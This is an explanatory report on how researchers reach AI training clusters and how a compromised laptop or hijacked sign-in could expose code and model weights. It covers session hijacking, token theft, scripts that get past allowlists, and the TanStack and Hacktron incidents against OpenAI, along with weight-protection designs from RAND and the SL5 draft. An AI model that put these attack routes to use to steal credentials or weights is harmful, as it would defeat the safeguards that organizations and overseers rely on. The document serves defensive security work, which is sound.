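# How researchers reach AI training clusters: virtual desktops, remote development, hosted notebooks and dedicated workstations

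## What happens when a researcher connects to a training cluster

A training cluster is a set of networked accelerators, storage and management servers on which an organization trains AI models. The accelerators are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of training. Researchers rarely sit near the cluster, so they connect to it from laptops through a remote session. Their code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) stay on the cluster. The session can take several forms: a code editor on the laptop that opens remote files, an editor or notebook in a web page, a whole desktop that runs on a server, or a separate locked-down computer for sensitive work. The choice affects how far an intruder on the laptop can get, and it also affects the researchers who have to work through the session all day.

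### A day's work on the cluster

AI companies mostly describe their arrangements only in outline, so this section uses a public machine, Isambard-AI, as its example. Isambard-AI is a British national research cluster in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes its design, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs it, publishes instructions for users.

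BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* describes how a researcher signs in to Isambard. The researcher's laptop holds a pair of keys for SSH, the standard protocol for typing commands on a remote machine over an encrypted connection. The private key stays on the laptop. The researcher runs a small program called Clifton, which opens the web page of a sign-in service. The service checks who the researcher is, usually through a university account, and issues a certificate confirming that the public key is theirs. The certificate expires after 12 hours.

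One SSH command then opens the session. The connection first reaches a bastion, a hardened relay host that only forwards SSH connections. Alam and colleagues built theirs from read-only images with a single port open to the internet, and gave it a "kill switch" that can cut off one user or all users. The connection next reaches a login node, a shared server that gives each user a command line and access to the cluster's files. Researchers may edit files, install software and move data there, but heavy computation is not allowed and BriCS staff can stop it without warning.

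Computation goes through the job scheduler, a program that queues requests from all users and assigns machines as they come free. Isambard uses Slurm. OpenAI runs its research clusters on Kubernetes, which can play a similar role, and signs people in through Microsoft's Azure Entra ID, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that the most common request on Isambard is a batch job. The researcher writes a script that names the program and the resources it needs, submits it, and can then log out. The job runs when its turn comes and writes its output to a file.

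Many jobs fail. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that on a Meta research cluster with about 16,000 GPUs and 7,200 job submissions a day, 24% of jobs ended because the program returned an error. On a cluster that served a single language-model project, failed jobs took up only 0.3% of GPU time, according to *SAKURAONE* (2026), which suggests that most of them crashed early. The researcher still has to read the log, fix the error and submit the job again. The University of Exeter's *Isambard 3 Practical Workshop* teaches the whole day's work as this loop: log in, prepare files, submit, check the output and repeat.

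Some problems need a live connection to the machine that runs the code. The researcher can ask the scheduler for a command line on a compute node (one of the servers that hold the accelerators), or open a notebook, a web page document with cells of code that run remotely and show their results underneath. Researchers use notebooks to debug models, explore data and tune settings. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that the GPUs reserved for a session are idle most of the time while people think and type, and *LooseLeaf* (2026) also reports that development takes far longer than execution. An interactive session may therefore stay open for hours but do little computing.

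Three smaller tasks make up the rest of the day's work, and each uses the connection differently. Plotting a training curve produces an image on the cluster that the researcher has to see on the laptop. Installing a package brings other people's code in from the internet. Copying a figure into a document takes data out, because the document is usually on the laptop or in an office suite separate from the cluster. The figure may be tiny, but a channel that carries it can also carry other files unless someone has built it to prevent that.

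### Why the training itself stays put

The laptop doesn't need to train anything, and for most jobs it couldn't. A single Isambard-AI compute node has four GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, 288 processor cores and about 460 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and one project can have 200 tebibytes of shared storage. Large runs use many such nodes. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs of 256 GPUs or more consumed 66% of GPU time on one of Meta's clusters and 52% on another. In the *SAKURAONE* data, jobs of 17 nodes or more made up 3.3% of jobs but used 73.3% of GPU time.

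A run's length matters as much as its size, because a large run can last for weeks and hardware fails along the way. Kokolis and colleagues measured a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a run on about 16,000 GPUs with 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The run therefore has to save its state at intervals (called checkpoints) and restart without waiting for a person or relying on a laptop that its owner may shut. Meta's clusters automatically put a job back in the queue when a hardware check fails.

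Small jobs are better suited to local work. More than 40% of the jobs on Meta's larger cluster used one GPU, for development or for evaluating a model. But each of those GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory, and the data was on the cluster's storage. Software can also be an obstacle. Isambard's main processors use the ARM design, so programs compiled for the x86 chips in many laptops will not run on them. A researcher can still try a toy version of a model on a laptop, but using the real data or weights there would mean copying what the organization wants to protect onto it. In practice, the choice between these designs affects the researcher's session but not where the computation runs.

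### The four zones of a cluster

A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides terms for describing the cluster's side of the connection. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center into four zones. The draft was released on July 27, 2026 for comment until September 25, so details may change. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, supply chain and personnel to other work.

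The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them. The data storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and models. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything else, and the job scheduler normally runs there too. Users and administrators connect through the access zone, which checks their identity and provides command lines, web portals, file transfer and tools for viewing data.

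NIST developed the zones for scientific supercomputers before applying them to AI, and the earlier documents cover ordinary user sessions in more detail. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for who may enter each zone; the final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026. Under the draft rules, every user connection from outside passes through the access zone. Researchers may enter a compute node only if the scheduler has assigned it to them. Only administrators may log in to the management zone or the storage servers.

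Researchers do not log in to the storage servers, but they can still reach the files, because the login and compute nodes present the storage as ordinary folders. According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), the only barriers between one user and another are often file permissions and the operating systems that enforce them. The zones keep researchers off the storage servers themselves, but do little to stop a signed-in researcher, or anyone who has taken over that researcher's session, from reaching files the researcher may read.

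The access zone is exposed because, as NIST points out, it is the only zone that connects directly to outside networks. Attackers can guess passwords there, hijack sessions or intercept connections. Users also share its machines, so one user may see the commands another has issued or use a port another has opened. Guo and Tomlinson explain that in an AI data center, the access zone also receives requests to run finished models and exchanges datasets with outside systems. Their advice on protecting the zone is mostly about those model requests and much less about researchers working at a command line.

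Real clusters do not match the diagram exactly. Isambard's sign-in service runs in a public cloud, physically separate from the supercomputer. Its login nodes are behind the bastion and not directly exposed to the internet. Its designers also added a fifth zone for security monitoring.

Operators disagree about how long a session should last. Guo and colleagues observe that clusters often don't ask a connected user to sign in again, since an interruption can ruin hours of debugging, and they suggest tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after the user disconnects. BriCS forbids persistent tmux sessions on its login nodes because they would last longer than the 12-hour certificate. It tells users to submit long debugging runs as jobs on compute nodes instead, but researchers then have to queue.

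### Four questions for comparing designs

SSH is the most common way into a cluster, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Logging into clusters*, with notebooks and web-based desktops as alternatives. Because one product can work in several ways, the answers to four questions describe a design better than a product name does.

Training code always runs on the cluster, but where the editor, its extensions, the terminal and the browser run depends on the setup. A remote editor runs its window on the laptop, and the terminal and most extensions on the remote machine. A virtual desktop runs the editor window on the server as well.

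Where a researcher's credentials are stored depends on how they connect. For SSH connections to Isambard, the private key and certificate are files on the researcher's laptop. When a researcher uses a notebook in a web page, the browser typically stores a session token, a piece of data that proves the user has already signed in and that may work for anyone who copies it.

A connection to the cluster may carry a picture, text or files. A virtual desktop sends the laptop a picture of the screen and receives keystrokes and mouse movements. An editor over SSH exchanges text, and whole files when the user asks for them. A hosted notebook can provide a command line as well as cells of code. For example, the JupyterLab page that BriCS offers its users includes a terminal.

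Access methods also differ in which side opens the connection, and Isambard provides three examples. With plain SSH, the laptop connects to an open port on the bastion. For notebooks, the cluster opens a connection outward to a public web address, and the browser connects to that address once the sign-in service has approved the user. BriCS's *Visual Studio Code (VS Code)* describes a tunnel, a connection that the remote machine opens outward to a relay. The researcher submits a job that starts the tunnel from a compute node, then joins from a browser or a desktop editor by signing in with a GitHub account. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop such a tunnel, because the compute node opens the connection from inside.

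The answers depend on the set-up and can differ even for the same tool. On its other machines, BriCS has users reach the same kind of notebook through an SSH connection from their laptop, so the SSH key is again one of the credentials that matter.

The table gives the usual answers for five designs. The privileged access workstation fits the table awkwardly because it is a locked-down device that replaces the laptop for sensitive work. The researcher still needs one of the other sessions, or plain SSH, to reach the cluster from it.

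| Design | Where the session's code runs | Where the credentials sit | What crosses the connection | Which side opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote editor over SSH or a tunnel | Window on the laptop; terminal and most extensions on the cluster | SSH key and certificate, or the tunnel account's sign-in, on the laptop | Text, commands and files | SSH: the laptop. Tunnel: the cluster calls out to a relay, and the laptop joins there |
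| Browser-based editor | Editor on a server; its web page in the laptop's browser | Session token in the browser | Text, commands and files, as web traffic | The browser, to a web address that the cluster may reach by calling out |
| Hosted notebook | Cells on a compute node; the notebook page in the browser | Session token in the browser; also an SSH key if the page travels over SSH | Code, results, plots and files | As for a browser-based editor, or the laptop over SSH |
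| Virtual desktop | Whole desktop on a server; a viewer on the laptop | Desktop sign-in on the laptop; cluster keys on the server | Picture out, keystrokes and mouse movements in; clipboard and files if the operator allows them | The laptop, usually to a gateway |
| Privileged access workstation | Viewer, editor or terminal on the workstation; the rest as in the session it uses | On the workstation, not on the everyday laptop | Whatever that session sends | Usually the workstation |

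## What an attacker gains from a compromised laptop

Most of the designs in the table leave a credential, an open session or both on the researcher's everyday laptop. The researcher also reads email, browses the web and installs software there, and any of these can bring in malicious code. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company guards its model weights, lists six routes an attacker might take, starting with compromised employee devices. That route includes malware in files, phishing (tricking someone into signing in on a fake page) and theft of the machine.

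"Compromised" can mean that a program copied a few files and exited, or that an intruder has watched the screen for a month. A defense that works well against the copying may do nothing about the intruder. Anyone who claims that a design "survives a compromised laptop" therefore needs to specify what the attacker can do on that laptop.

### Five questions and three cases

To assess a design, suppose that an attacker can already run code on the researcher's laptop, and then ask:

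1. Which stored secrets can the attacker copy?
2. Can the attacker use a session that the researcher has open?
3. What can the attacker see on the screen, and type in the researcher's place?
4. Which files are on the laptop itself?
5. How long does the attacker's access last after someone has cleaned the laptop?

What an attacker gains depends on how long the malicious code stays on the laptop and what rights it has. Three cases cover most of the range: one-time theft, resident malware and full control of the operating system.

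In a one-time theft, a program runs briefly with the user's rights, collects credentials, sends them to the attacker and stops. Security companies call such programs infostealers. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how infostealers take session cookies from the browser. Because many cookies stay valid for a long time, the thief can use an account without learning its password. Thieves often bundle and sell this access, so the person who uses a researcher's token may be a buyer who had no part in the infection.

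An attacker who copies a researcher's SSH key and 12-hour certificate from a laptop could connect to Isambard from another machine until the certificate expires, unless a passphrase protects the key. A session token copied from the browser may be more useful. If the researcher is still signed in to the service that issues certificates, and that service does not ask for a fresh sign-in, the token could be enough to obtain a new certificate for the attacker's own key.

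Resident malware also runs with the user's rights, but it remains on the laptop. It needs no administrator password, because any program the researcher runs can already read their files and open their connections. It can wait for the next sign-in and copy the new token, so a certificate's short lifetime gives little protection if the malware can also copy its replacement. It can also send commands through a connection that is already open. Operating systems limit some of what it can watch. For example, macOS requires the user's consent before a program can record the screen.

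With full control of the operating system, the attacker can read the memory of any program, record every keystroke, switch off security software and change what that software reports. Administrator rights on the laptop give no extra rights on the cluster, where the attacker still has only one researcher's access. For reaching the cluster, the main advantages over resident malware are therefore concealment, persistence and a way around defenses that run on the laptop.

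The table shows what each case yields when the organization relies on ordinary sign-in and has none of the further defenses described below.

| Question | One-time theft | Resident malware | Full control of the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored secrets | Keys, certificates and session tokens present at that moment | The same, plus each new one as the researcher signs in | The same, plus secrets in other programs' memory, but not keys locked inside a security chip |
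| Live session | Briefly, while the program runs; a copied token may open a second session elsewhere | Whenever the researcher is connected | Whenever the researcher is connected, with better means of hiding it |
| Screen and keyboard | Little | Much, within the limits of permission prompts | Everything |
| Files on the laptop | What the program can find and send quickly | Whatever the user can read | All of them |
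| Access after cleaning | Until the copied secrets expire or someone revokes them | The same, plus anything the attacker set up on the cluster | The same, and the cleaning itself is less certain |

Responders can easily neglect the last row during an incident. Wiping a laptop removes the malware but does not cancel a token the attacker has already copied. An attacker who used a live session may also have added a key to the researcher's cluster account or left a job in the queue. The organization therefore has to end the researcher's sessions, replace the keys and check both the cluster and the laptop for changes.

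### What a hardware security key protects

A hardware security key is a small device, often a USB stick, that a person touches to sign in. Anthropic lists such keys among its access controls. When someone signs in, the website sends a random challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the device signs the result with a private key that never leaves the device. Security keys are very effective against phishing because a signature made on a fake sign-in page covers that page's address, which makes it useless on the real site. An attacker could still use a password typed into the same page.

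A security key protects only the sign-in. Users would not put up with touching the key for every click, so after the sign-in the website gives the browser a session token and accepts that token from then on. The token is ordinary data, and according to Google's engineers, malware with access to a machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. A thief who copies the token can use the account without signing in or touching the key, so malware that runs for only a minute can compromise an account even if every employee has a security key.

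SSH has a similar gap. A security key can hold an SSH key and require a touch for each new connection, which leaves no usable key file for a thief to copy. But once a connection is open, anything sent through it needs no further touch.

### What other defenses change

Device-bound credentials limit the use of a copied token by tying the session to the laptop. In Google's version for web browsers, Device Bound Session Credentials, the laptop's security chip creates a key pair for each session when the user signs in. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if the browser proves that it still has the private key. The key cannot leave the chip, so a copied cookie soon stops working. Ackerman and colleagues report that Google saw a "significant reduction in session theft" on protected sessions, but they give no figure.

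According to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the feature became generally available for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows in May 2026, switched on by default. Other websites have to add support themselves. Feisty Duck's *Google Debuts Device Bound Session Credentials Against Session Hijacking* reports that about 60% of Windows installations have a suitable chip and that earlier attempts at the same idea failed. The missing chips matter less to an AI company that buys its employees' laptops, because it can require models that have one.

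Single sign-on is the larger gap for a training cluster. Under single sign-on, one service checks the user's identity and confirms it to many other applications, each of which may then issue its own token. Binding the first session to the laptop does not automatically bind the others, and Ackerman and colleagues describe extending the binding to them as work still under way. Someone assessing a cluster should therefore check for this binding at the notebook portal and every other web page on the route, as well as at the company's main sign-in page. SSH keys need separate protection.

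Where device binding works, a one-time theft yields little, and a copied cookie works for at most a short time after the laptop is cleaned. Device binding does not stop malware still on the laptop from using the session there, because the malware works through the same browser, which keeps renewing its cookies with the chip's signatures. Google's claims are consistent with this. They concern cookies taken off the device, and the Workspace announcement says only that the feature "reduces the risk" when malware is present.

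Before granting access, the sign-in service or a gateway may run a device health check to see whether the company manages the laptop, whether its updates are current and whether its security software is running. Google offers such rules as "context-aware access", which administrators can combine with device-bound sessions, and Anthropic lists both context-aware access and device health monitoring among its controls. A health check can stop a thief who uses a copied token on another computer, but only if the check relies on something the thief cannot copy, such as a key in the laptop's security chip, and the service repeats the check during the session. Malware on the laptop itself passes the check unless the security software has detected it. An attacker with full control of the laptop may be able to falsify the results, because the program that collects them runs on the compromised operating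 system.

Short session lifetimes make a stolen token less useful and shorten the attacker's access after the laptop is cleaned. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and cloud providers, sets a baseline token lifetime but allows flexibility, depending partly on whether the service can revoke tokens and detect a compromise. An organization that can cancel a stolen token within minutes has less need for it to expire within the hour, but cancellation, unlike expiry, depends on someone noticing the theft. Neither does much against malware that is still on the laptop, because it can steal the next token.

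Organizations can also require fresh approval before a sensitive step. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A copied token is no longer enough to reach the weights, and malware cannot physically touch the security key. Anthropic claims only that the compromise of one account becomes "less likely" to expose the weights, which seems right. The approval protects only the steps that require it, so malware on a researcher's laptop can still read any training code that the researcher can read without approval.

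Malware that acts through the researcher's own live session can get past all of these defenses together. Suppose a researcher signs in with a security key from a laptop that passes its health check. The session is an hour old and bound to the device, and a colleague has just approved access for a real experiment. The malware then sends a few commands over the same connection. The checks all passed correctly, because the right person is using the right laptop with a genuine approval. The organization can still limit what any session may do and how much data may leave through it, watch for unusual commands, or move sensitive work to a device that never opens email. None of these measures requires distinguishing the researcher's commands from the malware's at sign-in.

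### Two employee laptops at OpenAI

In May 2026, malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices through TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that on May 11 an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. One of those packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, affected over 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the Python package registry, including releases from the AI company Mistral.

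The attacker also used a stolen token to publish the packages. TanStack's release system, a build server run by GitHub, received a short-lived token for each release instead of storing a long-lived npm password. According to The Next Web, the attacker took over that server during a build, read the token from memory and used it immediately. The short lifetime gave no protection because the attacker was already on the machine that held the token. The malicious packages carried valid proof that they came from TanStack's own release system.

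OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, describes the two devices as part of the company's "corporate environment". OpenAI saw unauthorized access and attempts to extract credentials in a limited set of internal source code repositories that the two employees could reach. It confirmed that the attacker copied "only limited credential material" from those repositories, and no other information or code, but did not say what kind of credentials these were. Customers' passwords and API keys (the codes their programs use to access OpenAI's models) were not affected.

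OpenAI isolated the devices and the employees' accounts, ended user sessions and replaced all credentials across the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm. The affected repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A signing certificate lets an operating system confirm that an application comes from its stated maker, so someone who stole one might be able to pass off malware as an OpenAI product. OpenAI found no sign of this, but replaced the certificates and began releasing newly signed versions of all its applications.

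Mac users had to update by June 12. OpenAI did not revoke the old Mac certificate immediately, because revocation might have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine applications. Meanwhile, it worked with platform providers to stop further notarization with the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check on new software, and macOS blocks applications without it by default. The two employees' laptops were presumably restored long before June 12, but replacing what those laptops could reach took a month and involved every user of the Mac applications.

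The two employees' devices also lacked settings that OpenAI says would have prevented the malware from being downloaded. After an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source package, OpenAI had sped up the introduction of several protections. These included a package manager setting called minimumReleaseAge, which refuses any version published too recently, and software that checks where new packages come from. OpenAI was introducing them in phases and had not yet updated these two machines. The age setting is probably the one that would have stopped the download, since a check of origin might well have accepted packages that TanStack's real release system had signed.

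OpenAI's account gives some support, though weak, for keeping laptops apart from production systems. Malicious code ran on two employees' laptops, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached user data, production systems or intellectual property. But Mini Shai-Hulud spreads automatically and looks for credentials, and nothing in the account suggests that a person then used the two laptops to try to reach something more valuable. OpenAI saw no misuse of the stolen credentials, so the incident hardly tested the barriers that an intruder would have met next. The account does not mention training clusters or say what rights the malware had on the devices. It also comes from the company that had the incident, although an outside firm took part in the investigation.

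The separation was also less complete than the word "corporate" implies. An ordinary employee device could open repositories containing certificates used to sign software on customers' computers. For a training cluster, the equivalent would be a storage password or an administrator's key left in a code repository. Even if a design keeps weights and data off the laptop, an attacker can use the laptop to reach a repository containing a credential that opens them. An assessment of which files an attacker could find should therefore include the repositories that the laptop can read.

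### Allowing only approved programs

Allowlisting lets a laptop run only programs that the organization has approved, whereas many organizations try to recognize and block malicious ones. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put such controls on its devices, alongside endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches for suspicious behavior. It said the two together block "less sophisticated malware". Anthropic calls the controls a key part of its security strategy and says industry experience has shown them to be particularly effective against unauthorized or malicious software, but it gives no test results of its own.

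The modest wording fits the standard Anthropic was meeting, which covers criminal groups, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programs that target the company specifically.

If allowlisting stops malware from running, none of the five answers applies. A strict allowlist should stop a typical infostealer, which arrives as an unfamiliar program file. Researchers' laptops are harder to protect this way because researchers regularly run new code. Anthropic describes its mechanism as binary allowlisting, where "binary" means a compiled program file. But a malicious npm package is largely JavaScript, which runs in an interpreter that the organization has almost certainly approved, and the same is true of Python code. An allowlist that checks only program files would allow the interpreter to start and would not block the malicious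 script. Some products can also restrict scripts, but developers who may run only approved scripts cannot do much development.

The TanStack attack took this route, so an allowlist of program files would not have been a dependable defense against it. A minimum package age protects better against a poisoned update to a library the researcher already uses, because it gives other people time to find the malicious version first. The allowlist still helps against stray program files, so the two controls work well together. Code editor extensions raise a similar problem, since they run inside an approved editor.

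An allowlist's protection also depends on how many employees are exempt from it and whether those employees have access to the cluster. In the same report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

### An employee account taken over without a laptop

Every defense described so far is designed for an attack that starts on the researcher's device. In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security startup Hacktron, reached OpenAI's internal code without touching an employee's laptop. They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software called Discourse, according to *Hacking OpenAI*, the account they published in September under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). A flaw in how the forum handled uploaded images let them run code on its server. They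 used Anthropic's Claude models to find the flaw and write the attack.

The compromised forum was valuable mainly because people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts and OpenAI had misconfigured its single sign-on system. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the researchers could therefore take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who had logged in to the forum, with no action by the victim. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), traces this to sign-in tokens that the researchers obtained from the forum server, some of which also worked elsewhere.

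Several of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's code on GitHub, and the researchers used that connection to reach the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. They opened one harmless pull request (a proposed change to the code) as proof and stopped. According to rootxharsh and colleagues' timeline, all this happened on July 25, within about ten hours of their first access to the forum server. They had begun looking at the forum's image handling two days earlier. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after their first report. It later paid them $6,500 for the sign-in flaw but noted that its rules for such research excluded testing on the forum.

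*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". 第一财经 reports that it does not hold model weights. The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive, and OpenAI's review found that they made the code change and read a limited amount of code and information about private repositories. They stopped there, so their work does not show whether an attacker could have used the account to reach a training cluster.

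The defenses on the employee's laptop could not have helped. No unknown program ran there, so an allowlist had nothing to block, and a health check would have correctly passed the machine. A security key would have protected only the employee's original sign-in. A rule that staff may open ChatGPT only from a managed device might have helped, if OpenAI had applied it to these accounts. Even then, GitHub could not have checked the laptop, because the request came through Codex, under a connection the employee had set up earlier.

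The useful defenses were in the sign-in system. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend recording in each token which service it is for and what it permits, and a token issued for a help forum should not open anything else. OpenAI responded by narrowing the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens and revoking the affected tokens and sessions. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, adds that the weakness was not specific to Discourse, since any other service on the same sign-in path could have given an intruder the same result. Trent therefore argues for separating community accounts from the ones that lead to production. This separation closes the whole class of routes from community accounts to production, rather than just the route through one service's token.

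The size of the loss then depends on what one account can read. Plumb explains that GitHub lets an organization limit an application to chosen repositories and gives it tokens that expire after an hour, but these permissions cannot limit reading to part of a repository. Rules that require a review before anyone merges a change protect the code from tampering but don't stop anyone from reading it. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, recommends starting with the credential and asking which identity it represents, what it can read and write, and which other systems it can reach. For a training cluster, the inventory of credentials has to include tokens held by outside services as well as the keys on researchers' laptops. The five questions also apply to those services, with the service's server in place of the laptop.

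## Deciding which sessions may touch model weights

Malware that works through a researcher's session can do whatever that session allows, but a session on a machine with no route to the model weights cannot leak them, whatever is running on the researcher's laptop. An organization should therefore decide what sessions can do with weights before it compares editors or desktops. In some clusters, a researcher at a command line can open weight files like any other file. In others, the researcher can only submit code for someone else to review, and gets back a limited result.

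### From an open shell to reviewed code

The most permissive design gives the researcher a shell (a command line) on a machine where the weight storage appears as a folder. The researcher can load a model into a notebook, print a layer, change a few numbers and run it again. An attacker in the same session can copy the folder with one command. Monitoring software may not flag that command, since researchers routinely copy checkpoints.

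Two-party authorization lets researchers keep their shell but blocks the weights folder until a second person approves access for a limited time. A dishonest employee then has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Malware on the laptop can still wait for a genuine approval, so against malware the control mainly limits how long the weights are exposed. If a researcher needs the weights for four hours a week, a hijacked session can reach them for about 2% of the week.

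A narrower design lets researchers use the weights only through a program that loads them and offers a few operations, such as answering a prompt or starting a fine-tuning job (further training on new examples). Researchers have no access to the weight files, so they cannot copy them directly.

The strictest design bans interactive work on the machines that hold the weights. The researcher writes code elsewhere, reviewers test and sign it, and those machines run only signed code. For the researcher, this resembles submitting an ordinary batch job, with a review before it enters the queue. Malware on the researcher's laptop could alter the code before it is submitted, so the security of the weights depends on how well reviewers catch malicious changes.

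### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report.

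| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules for reaching weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The least capable | Access only for relevant groups of employees; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a security key for sensitive actions; access may include the whole development team |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Use only through software that makes copying harder; multi-party authorization; fewer people with access |
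| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage; a limit on output speed built into hardware; special hardware for every outside connection |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised access for everyone |

SL2 permits an open shell, but with a stricter sign-in than most services use. RAND asks users to touch their security key at every interaction with the weights, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch. With a 60-second limit, malware in the session would have to act within a minute of a touch.

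SL3 is the first level designed to defend against someone who already has an employee's access. RAND's researchers explain that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's device, since both start with the same permissions. An organization that worries about compromised laptops therefore needs at least SL3, and even that level rules out an open shell with the weights in a folder.

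The specialists agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces make the number matter less, because researchers can use a model through a restricted program without having read access to its files.

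### What Anthropic and OpenAI have described

Two-party authorization is one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic announced in May 2025. The controls are meant to stop roughly the same attackers as SL3, but Anthropic listed defenses against more sophisticated insiders as future work.

Anthropic also introduced preliminary egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Weight files are very large, so a thief has to send an unusual amount of data or spend a long time sending it. Either gives the security team a chance to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic expects to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who has "significantly compromised" its other systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It also reported a side benefit, since its staff had to find out which data was leaving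 and why before they could set a limit.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a similar approval system a year earlier. An internal service called AccessManager sent each request to the approvers named for that resource in a written policy. Access to storage that held model weights needed more than one approval and expired unless renewed. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people checked the result. The approvals applied to storage, which suggests that an approved researcher could read the weight files directly.

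OpenAI allowed outgoing traffic only to internet destinations on an allowlist. If an approved destination accepts uploads, as a code-hosting service does, an attacker could send weights to it. Only an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave, or an alert would then hinder the theft. OpenAI kept its detection methods secret and said that research sometimes required exceptions to its controls, with other safeguards in their place.

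OpenAI has since tightened security in its research environment, mainly because of what its own models might do. It announced the changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), after a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It has also cut back standing privileges (permissions an account holds all the time) and separated riskier jobs from the internet, so that one compromised job does not by itself give access to it. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from this work. These measures should also hinder a human intruder, but OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether it has changed who may read weights.

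### The SL5 Standard and its weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest published design. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies, and it translates RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements that a company could build to. The text is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the task force wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

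Under the draft, a company keeps model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network may use encrypted links to join several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Within it, Weight Enclaves hold the protected weights and every system that has to read them. Each enclave is a smaller isolated network at a single site, and no network link may directly join two enclaves.

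The protected models are trained, fine-tuned and run inside enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding environments there, which rules out notebooks, remote editors and presumably a general-purpose shell. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, and the accelerators run only signed code. Researchers outside the enclave can still send requests to a model through an API.

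Researchers have more freedom in the rest of the air-gapped network, where they can try out code that has not passed full human review if it runs in a confined environment (a physical or virtual machine with few privileges). Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend this for automated research, in which a protected model designs experiments and the confined machines run them. The protected weights stay in the enclave, so a faulty or malicious experiment has no direct access to them. Less sensitive models can also run outside the enclaves.

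Every access point to the network, even for work outside the enclaves, has to be in a Red Zone, a hardened facility that follows US government rules for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets. It has shielding against radio signals, interlocking doors at each entrance and no wireless devices. Researchers therefore cannot connect from an everyday laptop at home or at an ordinary desk, so malware on such a laptop cannot hijack a session. An attacker has to get harmful code or data carried into the network instead. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it before anyone brings it in.

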